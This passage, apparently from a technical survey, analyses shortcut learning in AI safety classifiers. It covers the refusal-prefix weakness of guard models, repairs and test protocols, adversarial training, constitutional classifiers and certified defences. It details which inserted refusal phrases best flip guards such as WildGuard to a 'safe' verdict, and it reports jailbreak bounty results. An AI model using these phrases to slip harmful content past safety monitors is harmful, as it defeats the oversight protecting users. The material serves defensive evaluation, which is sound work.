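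The researchers tested it on CivilComments with an artificial shortcut added. Wizwand's table of published results, *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection*, lists a worst-group accuracy of 39.6%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training and 24.0% for last-layer retraining. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.2%. The improvement is large, but a classifier that mislabels about 60% of its worst group still relies heavily on the shortcut or has learned little else.

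The main risk for a safety gate is the choice of tokens. The method, like Tasawong and colleagues' prediction-time correction, can suppress a word the gate needs, such as "bomb". It might avoid this if other training signals keep harmful and harmless texts apart, but its published tests cover only sentiment, toxicity, emotion and inference, and don't include a guard model.

Aligning representations may also matter less than it seems. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) combines a penalty that limits the influence of suspicious tokens on the output with one that keeps the representations of a text and its counterfactual version close together. The classifier did best without the second penalty on the hardest transfers between domains.

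## Refusal phrases placed in front of harmful responses

A language model can write "I cannot fulfill your request" and then comply anyway. A guard model that checks responses should block such an answer if the rest of it is harmful, but it may have learned to treat any response containing a refusal as safe. Feng and colleagues studied how this shortcut arises from guard models' training data and how to repair the trained models.

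### An empty cell in the training data

They counted how often refusals and harm occur together among responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labeled safe | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
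| Compliance, labeled safe | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "safe", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". The odds ratio between refusal and safety in GR-Train is about 1,250, compared with 16 for sentence form and harm in the running example. The two counts overlap because Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, took 86,759 of GR-Train's 127,544 examples from WildGuard's training set.

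The labeling procedure may explain the zero. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) gave language models synthetic prompts both with an instruction to refuse and with an instruction to comply. GPT-4 then labeled the responses, and the labeling prompt in the paper asks about harm only if the response is not a refusal. A response that GPT-4 considered a refusal was therefore very unlikely to be labeled "harmful".

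Their instructions to the human annotators who labeled the test set were to count a response that first refuses and then complies as compliance. Under that rule, bomb instructions after an apology belong in the last row of the table, so the zero would remain even if the data contained thousands of such responses. Feng and colleagues don't report the more important number, which is how many of the 8,341 harmful responses contain a refusal phrase. It is probably small, because the models had instructions either to refuse or to comply. A short program could count these responses, starting from the list of refusal phrases that Rao and colleagues published for another purpose.

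### Inserting a refusal

To test whether guard models rely on refusal phrases, Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence into harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. They used the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set and three refusals modeled on the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix. One was "I cannot fulfill your request", another added an apology, and the third began with a greeting. As controls, they inserted "Here is the information you requested", "This topic involves safety considerations" and "The capital of France is Paris".

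The flip rate in the table is the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to safe. The controls also use three insertions, which makes the comparison fair. All insertions are at the start of the response.

| Guard model | Training data | Harmful responses caught | Flip rate, refusals | Flip rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
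| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 with reasoning | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 190 of the 282 harmful responses before the insertion, and adding a refusal flipped its verdict on more than half of those. The apology version alone reached the full 37.7%, so an attacker wouldn't need to try several sentences. This weakness doesn't show up in ordinary benchmark scores. On unmodified responses, WildGuard's F1 was 75.9%, slightly above the Llama Nemotron guard's 74.0%.

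The controls aren't all fully neutral. "Here is the information you requested" signals compliance, which could make a guard more likely to label a response harmful. The sentence about Paris doesn't have this problem, and it flipped only 0.7% of responses for WildGuard, 3.2% for the small GuardReasoner and 2.1% for the large one. The refusals clearly affect these three models beyond the effect of adding a sentence.

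### Wording, position and model size

Feng and colleagues also tested parts of the refusals on WildGuard.

| Inserted text | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| "fulfill your request" | 0.0% |
| "I cannot" | 4.6% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 10.0% |
| "I cannot fulfill your request" | 21.4% |
| "I apologize" | 7.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 16.0% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" | 37.7% |

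They conclude that phrases expressing a more complete refusal have a larger effect. But the complete sentences also appeared most often in WildGuard's training data, so the table can't separate the effect of meaning from that of familiarity. Their appendix suggests that familiarity matters a lot for WildGuard. "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic" is a complete refusal, but it flipped only 7.1% of the responses, fewer than the fragment "I cannot fulfill". For the small GuardReasoner, the same sentence had the highest flip rate of the six refusals in the appendix, at 18.9%. A list of dangerous phrases for one guard model may therefore not apply well to another.

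A refusal can also flip a classifier's verdict when it appears later in the response. WildGuard's flip rate was 18.9% with the refusal in the middle and 19.6% with it at the end. On the Aegis2 test set, the rate was between 55% and 59% at all three positions. The researchers published control results only for the start of the response, so some of the effect in the middle or at the end could come from inserting any sentence.

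Smaller models were usually more vulnerable. In the three families with two sizes (GuardReasoner, LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard), the smaller model's flip rate was 6 to 7 points higher on average. The training data of LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard isn't public. The evidence that their 8B versions are vulnerable is fairly weak. On WildGuard's test set, refusals at the start flipped their verdicts on 6.4% and 6.0% of the responses, compared with 4.3% and 3.9% for the controls, a difference of about six responses for each model. LlamaGuard 3 8B's flip rate reached 23.9% with refusals at the end of responses in the Aegis2 test set, but that test had no control.

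Larger models aren't always less prone to this shortcut. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general-purpose language models which of two responses was safer. The two were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the right answer was a tie. The net preference for the apologetic version, meaning how much more often a model chose it than the other one, was 66 points for Llama 3 70B, 48 for Llama 3 8B, and 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

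These numbers exaggerate the practical effect, because even a slight preference can decide between two otherwise identical texts. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from different models, adding the apology changed the win rates by at most 15 points. Still, the results show that even models that weren't built as guards can react to refusals.

#### Does the guard mistake the whole response for a refusal?

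WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. In 62% of the cases where an inserted sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict from compliance to refusal. WildGuard outputs the refusal verdict first, and its training data contain no harmful refusals to harmful prompts, so mistaking a response for a refusal probably leads to the wrong harm verdict in many cases. In most of the other 38%, WildGuard presumably still classified the response as compliance but labeled it safe. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the refusal verdict changed in only 19% of the flips.

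WildGuard's refusal verdict also matters because researchers use it to measure how often models refuse. At least one of the three sentences changed this verdict to "refusal" for 52% of the harmful responses. A study could therefore count a model as refusing when it apologizes and then complies. *PatchBench* (2026) relies on WildGuard for refusal scores and checked them against human judgments.

### The guards trained on Aegis2

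The two guards trained on Aegis2 data reacted barely more to refusals than to the control sentences. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) built this data set of 34,248 examples mostly from existing prompts. Mistral 7B, an early open model, wrote the first set of responses and complied with many harmful requests, which left few refusals. Ghosh and colleagues then had Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 refusals. Some were direct, and others offered different help, explained the possible consequences or moved the conversation to a safer topic.

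Feng and colleagues suggest that this variety explains the low flip rates. If safe responses take many forms, a stock refusal phrase is a less useful sign of safety. But the 5,200 new responses are all safe, so a guard cannot learn from them that harmful content can follow a refusal. By themselves, the direct refusals among them should even strengthen the association between refusal phrases and safety. The labeling may also help explain the low flip rates. Three language models judged directly whether each response was safe, so a response by Mistral that apologized and then complied could be labeled "harmful". There is no published count of such responses.

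The comparison between guards is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the guards differ in much more than their refusals. WildGuard is based on Mistral 7B. GuardReasoner 8B and the guard that Ghosh and colleagues trained are both based on Llama 3.1 8B, but GuardReasoner was trained on several times as much data, writes out its reasoning and had all its weights updated in training. The 8B versions of LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard also came within about two points of their controls, and nobody outside the companies that built them knows whether their training data resemble Aegis2.

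Models that would allow a better test already exist. Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard with and without the 5,200 responses and found nearly the same average F1 on outside benchmarks (0.808 and 0.803). Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained the same Llama model separately on WildGuardMix and Aegis2, and average F1 was 0.841 and 0.846. Neither group inserted refusals into harmful responses. Doing so with the first pair of models would isolate the effect of the added refusals, and doing so with the second would show whether the choice of data set matters when the base model and training method stay the same.

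### Switching off part of the network

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards with sparse complementary masking, which permanently switches off a small part of a network. They left out the two Aegis2 guards because those had little to repair. The method comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to backdoors, hidden behaviors trained into a model and activated by a trigger phrase. A refusal phrase resembles such a trigger, except that nobody planted it on purpose. In *SafeSeek*, switching off 0.42% of the model's components reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4%.

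For guards that give a verdict directly, the repair has five steps:

1. The developer inserts the three refusals at the start of harmful responses from WildGuardMix and collects 300 cases in which the guard's verdict flips. Another 150 responses, half refusals and half compliant, stay unmodified.
2. Every attention head and every neuron gets a switch that is either on or off. Attention heads pass information between words, and the neurons process it at each word. The guard's own weights don't change.
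3. The switches divide the network into two branches. The retained branch contains the components that are on, and the complementary branch contains those that are off. Both use the rest of the network, such as the part that converts words into numbers.
4. Training adjusts the switches until the retained branch reproduces the guard's original output on the 150 unmodified responses, while the complementary branch reproduces its wrong verdicts on the 300 flipped ones.
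5. The developer sets the weights of the complementary branch to zero and keeps the rest.

The training loss is

10 · L(retained branch, unmodified responses) + L(complementary branch, flipped responses) + 10 · S

L is the usual prediction loss, and S measures how much of the network is in the complementary branch and is included to keep that branch small. Ordinary training works by small changes, so it can't adjust a switch that is only on or off. Each switch therefore has a continuous value behind it. The program rounds this value to 0 or 1 when it runs the network, but ignores the rounding when it calculates the next adjustment.

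The retained branch is never trained on harmful responses that start with a refusal and are labeled with the correct verdict. The method instead relies on the shortcut being in components the guard doesn't need. GuardReasoner needs a different procedure because its written reasoning changes along with its verdict. For this model, the researchers compared two refusals inserted into the same response, one that flipped the verdict and one that didn't, and trained the retained branch on the correct output.

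Fitting the switches takes at most a few hours on one A100 GPU, and the repaired guard runs no slower than the original. The repair switched off 0.5% of WildGuard's attention heads and 8.6% of its neurons. Both were needed, because switching off only the heads left a flip rate of 16.0%, while switching off only the neurons brought the flip rate to zero but left a guard that caught just 30% of harmful responses. A guard that misses most harmful responses has few verdicts left to flip, so a low flip rate is only informative alongside the detection rate.

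### Results and false positives

The next table shows the results on WildGuard's test set with refusals at the start of the response. The numbers of blocked safe responses were calculated from the F1 scores and detection rates in the paper.

| Guard model | Flip rate | Harmful responses caught (of 282) | Safe responses blocked (of 1,406) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 190 → 203 | 29 → 47 |
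| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 209 → 216 | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 213 → 220 | 42 → 44 |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 181 → 218 | 79 → 168 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 176 → 218 | 37 → 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 216 → 207 | 68 → 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 229 → 232 | 69 → 72 |

The average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also fell for refusals in positions that the researchers hadn't used to fit the switches, from 7.7% to 2.3% in the middle of the response and from 12.2% to 2.8% at the end. It fell on other data too, from 20.4% to 4.1% on the Aegis2 test set and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, another collection of labeled responses.

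Feng and colleagues describe ordinary performance as broadly preserved, since the average F1 on WildGuard's test set barely changed (75.3% before and 75.0% after). But the mix of errors did change. Together, the seven guards caught 100 more harmful responses and blocked 200 more safe ones, raising false positives from 366 to 566. The tradeoff was better on the Aegis2 test set, where they caught 185 more harmful responses and blocked 157 more safe ones. The additional false positives would matter more in ordinary traffic, where harmful responses are rare.

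The repaired guards thus tend to label responses "harmful" more often, which by itself makes flips to "safe" less likely. Lowering the original guard's threshold could have a similar effect. This is a serious concern for the two LlamaGuard models, whose false positives more than doubled. But more frequent "harmful" verdicts can't explain all of the improvement, because GuardReasoner 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B blocked only two or three more safe responses and still flipped much less often. WildGuard's improvement also looks too large to be explained by 18 more false positives.

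For the LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard models, the flip rates after the repair are lower than those the control sentences produced before it. The repair therefore seems to have changed more than the guards' reaction to refusals. Control results for the repaired guards would help to explain this, but the researchers didn't publish them. A developer could also lower the original guard's threshold until it blocks as many safe responses as the repaired guard, then compare their flip rates.

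The repair slightly reduced the guards' recognition of genuine refusals. The five guards that give a refusal verdict recognized 96.9% of refusals on average, down from 98.9%, and WildGuard fell from 98.0% to 93.1%. It is unclear whether genuine refusals are among the safe responses that the repaired guards now block. Blocking refusals would do users little harm, since they weren't getting an answer anyway, but blocking helpful answers would do more.

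#### The same three refusals

The most important gap is that the researchers tested the repaired guards only with the three refusals they had used to fit the switches. The test positions and two of the data sets were new.

The appendix tests three more refusals, but only on the original guards. WildGuard's flip rate barely changed, from 37.7% with three sentences to 38.1% with six. The small GuardReasoner's rose from 21.7% to 28.1%, so the three-sentence rate understates that model's weakness even against simple phrases. The two GuardReasoner models also kept the highest flip rates after the repair. Testing the repaired guards on the additional refusals would be easy. "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request" would be a weak test because it is close to one of the original three, but the sentence about "information or guidance" would be more informative. Even that would only test a fixed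 phrase, and an attacker can search for more effective ones.

### Repairing the training data

A developer who can retrain WildGuard could try the three remedies for shortcuts in training. Two of them fail on WildGuardMix as it is.

Reweighting fails because WildGuardMix lacks overlap. In GR-Train, the formula from the section on adjustment gives each of the 114 refusals labeled harmful a weight of about 83 and reduces the effective sample size from 43,074 to about 2,200. If many of those 114 are genuine refusals mislabeled as harmful, reweighting would teach the guard to block refusals. Labels for harm in responses are often uncertain. Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels 82% of the time in a check of 500 items for WildGuardMix.

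Invariant risk minimization fails because the shortcut doesn't vary between sources. In WildGuardMix, all refusals to harmful prompts are labeled "safe", whichever language model wrote them.

New examples could solve both problems. As with the phrase about a workplace safety course, the developer can insert refusal phrases into existing harmful responses and keep the label. In WildGuardMix, 82% of the safe responses to harmful prompts are refusals. If all of these contain a refusal phrase and none of the harmful responses do, adding a phrase to about 6,900 of the 8,341 harmful responses would make such phrases equally common under both labels. The developer could also vary the share of harmful responses with an added phrase between sources, which would create the variation that invariant risk minimization relies on. But with enough of these examples, ordinary training might be sufficient.

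The new examples could create another shortcut. If every long text after a refusal in the training data is harmful, the guard may learn to block any response that continues after refusing, including one that declines a dangerous request and then offers safe help. The training data therefore also need safe responses that continue after a refusal. The redirections in Aegis2 are a good source of these, so they would complement the new harmful examples, though they can't replace them.

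Feng and colleagues didn't compare their repair with this simpler approach. They could have briefly trained each guard on its 300 flipped responses with the correct labels, then measured the flip rate and false positives again. A fair comparison would vary the wording and position of the refusals in training and hold out some refusals for testing.

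## Testing against prefixes chosen by an attacker

Balancing weakens only the cues a developer has named, invariant risk minimization weakens only those that vary between sources, and counterfactual pairs weaken only those that occur in the pairs. An adversarial prefix is text that someone places before a prompt or response to change the gate's verdict without changing the harmful content. An attacker can use any text that has this effect, whether or not it relies on those cues.

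Suppose a gate's estimate of intent is correct for 90% of prompts in every source, so it meets the criterion of invariant risk minimization. Suppose also that for each harmful prompt the gate catches, one in 1,000 possible prefixes makes the estimate wrong. A test with random prefixes would measure a flip rate of about 0.1%, but an attacker who can find such a prefix for each prompt would get every harmful prompt through. Testing on new users or new topics would hardly reveal the problem, because people almost never write those prefixes by accident.

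Kamath and colleagues point out that handling the worst case requires more than the invariance the method is meant to find, even for shifts without an attacker. Having the same joint distribution of features and labels in every environment would be enough, but they consider this condition too strict. An attacker would break it anyway, because inserting text changes the features of harmful items.

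### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define the difference precisely. They write the label y as +1 or −1 and scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes each input as harmfully as the rules allow:

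average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ ] > 0

In the running example, sentence form agrees with the label for 80% of prompts, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The estimate of intent agrees for 90%, so its usefulness is 0.8. If an attacker can rephrase every harmful prompt as a question, sentence form scores −1 on harmful prompts and still 0.6 on safe ones, for an average of −0.2. If the attacker can find a prefix that makes the estimate of intent wrong for every harmful prompt, its average is −0.1. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness without an attacker, so it does not discourage the classifier from using either feature.

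Ilyas and colleagues showed how much information fragile features can carry. They slightly changed each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, most of the new labels were wrong. Yet a network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the visible content in the training images consistently pointed to the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

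Such features also predict the label on ordinary test images, so they aren't coincidences in the training set. They could be equally predictive in every source, and then comparing sources wouldn't expose them. A developer also can't balance the data by a pattern that nobody can see or name. The experiment used images, so it doesn't measure how much guard models depend on similar features in text.

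Fragile features also differ in how easily a developer can remove them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates data set artifacts, which are independent of the robust features, from fragile patterns that are entangled with robust ones. The artifacts are close to what this field calls shortcuts. Removing the entangled patterns could also remove information the classifier needs. Some attacks may use no feature of the data and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist. Cleaning the training data isn't aimed at these flaws.

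### The causal explanation of attacks

Some researchers are more optimistic about causal methods. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) concludes that classifiers are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious correlations. In its causal graph, content determines an image's label, while content and style together determine the image. Content and style are independent but become correlated once the image is given, much as a quality filter can make grammar correlate with harm. A network can then use style to predict the label, which an attacker can exploit.

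However, the experiments don't show that removing spurious correlations is enough. The defence mainly consists of training on images altered to fool the network, and without its causal terms it becomes ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the causal terms raised accuracy under a standard attack from 51.9% to 54.4%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.6% to 80.4%. With a larger network and a tougher set of attacks, they raised accuracy from 49.6% to 51.6%.

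Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found evidence against the causal explanation. Adversarial training had made most of the 20 image classifiers they tested more dependent on a spurious feature, the background. On a test that swaps backgrounds between classes, 14 of the 20 lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. In the most extreme case they mention, the relative loss was 18.9% for the adversarially trained classifier and 9.7% for the ordinary one.

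This is because their attacker can change the image only by a limited amount. If the classifier uses only the relevant features, the attacker can concentrate the whole change on those. Using the background as well forces the attacker to divide the change between the two. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted images so that color predicted the class. A stronger correlation made the network more accurate under attack, as long as the correlation also held in the test data. They call the claim that spurious correlations cause vulnerability "incomplete".

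This protection probably doesn't carry over to prefixes, because it depends on the spurious feature being hard to change. Altering a few pixels can't replace an image's background, but an attacker can easily add a refusal or a mention of a workplace safety course to text. Removing known shortcuts should therefore help more against prefixes than these image results suggest. But the image results do show that, of robustness to a shift and robustness to an attacker, one can improve while the other gets worse, so a developer has to measure both.

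### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a safety gate by confounder adjustment, invariant risk minimization or counterfactual pairs and then tested it with optimized prefixes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the closest work on guards, describes a guard that tracks risk across a conversation. The guard had learned shortcuts specific to each family of threats. These improved its scores on familiar data but failed on paraphrases and caused false alarms in ordinary conversations.

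To remove cues specific to each threat family, the developers added a component that predicts the family from the guard's internal features, then trained the features to make this prediction fail. They also tried aligning the features' statistics across families, which they recommend when the first method is unstable. The paper calls the first method "family-adversarial training", but the adversary is part of the network, not an attacker. Paraphrases and unseen threat families test robustness to distribution shift, since nobody chooses them to defeat the finished guard.

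*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) addresses attacks on text classifiers in general, not safety classifiers in particular. It argues that attacks exploit confounders, and that intervening on these confounders leads to much the same objective as randomized smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an input.

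The missing experiment would not be hard to design. A developer could train copies of the same base model, one with ordinary training and one with each causal method, adjust them all to the same false-positive rate, and give one attacker the same budget against each. As a control, another copy should be trained on an equal number of unpaired examples, as in a test of HaloGuard's twins.

### Repeated tries

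Flip rates for single prefixes can look reassuringly low. If each prefix flips 5% of harmful items and the prefixes act independently, the share that at least one of 20 prefixes flips is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With real prefixes, an item that is vulnerable to one is often vulnerable to others. This lowers the figure by an amount that depends on how vulnerability is distributed across items. In each row of the table, a single prefix flips 5% of items on average.

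| Vulnerable items | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 5% per try | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| Half, at 10% per try | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| One in ten, at 50% per try | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who reports only the average for a single prefix can't distinguish these cases. The useful figure is the union, the share of items that at least one prefix flips. For WildGuard, the items flipped by the three refusal sentences overlapped completely, but those flipped by a more varied list might overlap less.

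The operator partly controls how many tries an attacker gets. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the gate can test as many prefixes as their computers allow, while one who has to use a company's service may lose the account after a few blocked requests. A test should therefore report results for several different limits on tries, along with what the attacker could observe.

### A test protocol

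A gate can resist almost any attack by blocking more of all traffic, so the developer should choose the threshold on benign traffic before the attack tests and keep it fixed during them. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for most of their classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. In production, three systems calibrated this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of traffic, so a benign data set gives only a rough estimate of the real rate. The estimate also depends on sample size, since at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign texts produce about ten false positives, typically give or take about three by chance.

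The tester then inserts text into harmful items and confirms that they are still harmful. Each row of this table describes a test and what a low flip rate would show.

| Inserted text | What a low flip rate shows |
|---|---|
| Neutral text of matching length | Insertion by itself rarely changes the verdict |
| Phrases from the training data | Training worked for those phrases |
| Phrases withheld from training | The gate has learned more than a list |
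| Withheld phrases in unseen positions | The result doesn't depend on one position |
| Many phrases per item, with any flip counted | Picking the best phrase from this list gains an attacker little |
| Text from an adaptive attacker | This attacker found few weaknesses within the stated budget |

The neutral text controls for the effect of adding any prefix at all. If a refusal flips 20% of items and neutral text flips 15%, the refusal's content accounts for little of the effect, but an attacker still gets 20% through. The tester should also insert every phrase into benign items, because a gate that blocks anything with an unusual opening would be useless despite having a flip rate of zero.

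Phrases withheld for testing should differ in kind from those used in training. If training used apologies, a claim of authorization or an educational pretext is a better test than another apology. Even with no flips among 282 items, the true flip rate for that list could be about 1%, and the result doesn't apply to phrases that aren't on the list.

Reports of successful fixes often concern a known attack technique. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one previously reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Blocking a known bypass is valuable because attackers reuse what works, but this result belongs in the second row of the table.

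An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes tactics in response to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and reports that all remained vulnerable to optimized attacks, but were more robust on the most severe risks.

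A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, so its value depends on how much effort went into it. The tester should publish the attacker's hours, number of queries, access to scores or weights, and definition of success. The result also applies only to the version of the gate that was tested. For example, attack results from before Anthropic rewrote its biology rules don't describe the later gate, even though it still restricts work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

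### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the training objective. Instead of the average loss on ordinary texts, the developer minimizes the average of the worst losses:

min over f of average [ max over permitted prefixes of ℓ(f(prefix + x), y) ]

Nobody can check every possible prefix, so the maximum covers only the prefixes that a search has found. A better search may still find prefixes that defeat the trained gate.

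In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach on a guard with 300 million parameters. They identified training prompts that were difficult for the guard, excluded the most extreme 20% as probable errors, and fine-tuned a larger model to generate similar prompts. They then trained the guard further on 10,000 of the new prompts. The table shows F1 on four benchmarks.

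| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| ToxicChat | 68.6% | 57.2% |
| HarmBench | 83.9% | 87.4% |
| WildGuard | 81.8% | 84.8% |

On ToxicChat, F1 fell by 11 points, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 73.7% to 78.3%. The guard had become better at ranking prompts by harm, but its threshold was less well placed. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so F1 there depends only on recall, and the change in F1 implies that recall rose from about 72% to 78%. A guard that blocked more prompts of every kind would also improve on HarmBench. Comparing both versions at the same false-positive rate would have separated better ranking from a greater tendency to block.

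Ilin and colleagues also rewarded the generator directly for causing a high loss in the guard. It soon produced unsafe text where the label called for safe text, and vice versa, because a mislabeled example raises the loss as effectively as a hard one. Anyone using such a loop therefore has to check the labels independently. Since all four benchmarks are fixed collections, the scores don't measure how the guard would perform against someone searching for its remaining errors.

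### Constitutional classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained gates on a much broader mixture in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which preceded Cunningham and colleagues' system. They started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples without changing their meaning, which is the same idea as surface pairs with a constant label. They also trained on new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known ones, which is a form of adversarial training.

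Their gate for responses gives a score after every token and stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold, so a harmless opening can't average out a high score later in the response. The opening could still lower the later scores, though, because the gate reads it along with the rest.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody met the standard for success, which was a single strategy that obtained answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to meet it because the surrounding software let the answer continue briefly after the gate had flagged it, a flaw that a test of the classifier alone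 would have missed.

This early version refused far more requests than later ones. The improved version raised refusals in production by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. The system refused over 95% of held-out attack attempts with the improved version, compared with 14% without classifiers. That result comes from an automated test, whereas the thousands of hours of human effort went into testing the early version, which had the higher refusal rate. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful questions.

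Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in enough detail. The costs in the table are relative to the older design.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
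| Separate prompt and response gates | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One gate that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small gate, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and a gate together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system clearly uses less compute than the first, but its gain in robustness is less certain. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this favorable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the protected model and some of the questions and payments changed. In the table, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new design explains little of the drop in refusals from the earlier 0.38%.

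The probe in the last system is the same type of classifier that failed badly on new data after training on one harmful and one harmless collection, but this one had much broader training data and used activations from all layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate gate had less in common than the errors of two separate gates. Combining the probe's score with the gate's therefore makes sense against an attacker, who has to find text that gets past both.

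Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants in the bounty program also found no such strategy for the third system, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Better-equipped attackers may therefore succeed where a bounty program's participants failed.

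Fable 5's deliberately strict launch safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were correct.

### Erase-and-check

One defence comes with a guarantee that holds whatever text the attacker chooses. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose erase-and-check, a procedure that runs an existing gate on the input and on shortened copies of it:

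1. The developer chooses d, the greatest number of inserted tokens to defend against.
2. The procedure erases up to d tokens from the input in every way that the chosen type of attack allows.
3. The gate classifies the original input and every shortened copy.
4. The procedure blocks the input if the gate flags any of them.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened copies is exactly the original prompt. The procedure therefore blocks the altered prompt whenever the gate detects the original. This means the detection rate on attacked prompts is at least the gate's detection rate on the original harmful prompts, so measuring the guarantee doesn't require running an attack. The gate's detection rate on the original prompts was 92% for Llama 2, which Kumar and colleagues prompted to act as a gate, and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT.

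The guarantee makes a large difference. Without it, an automated search reduced the plain DistilBERT gate's detection rate from 100% on clean prompts to zero by adding at most 20 tokens.

#### What the guarantee costs

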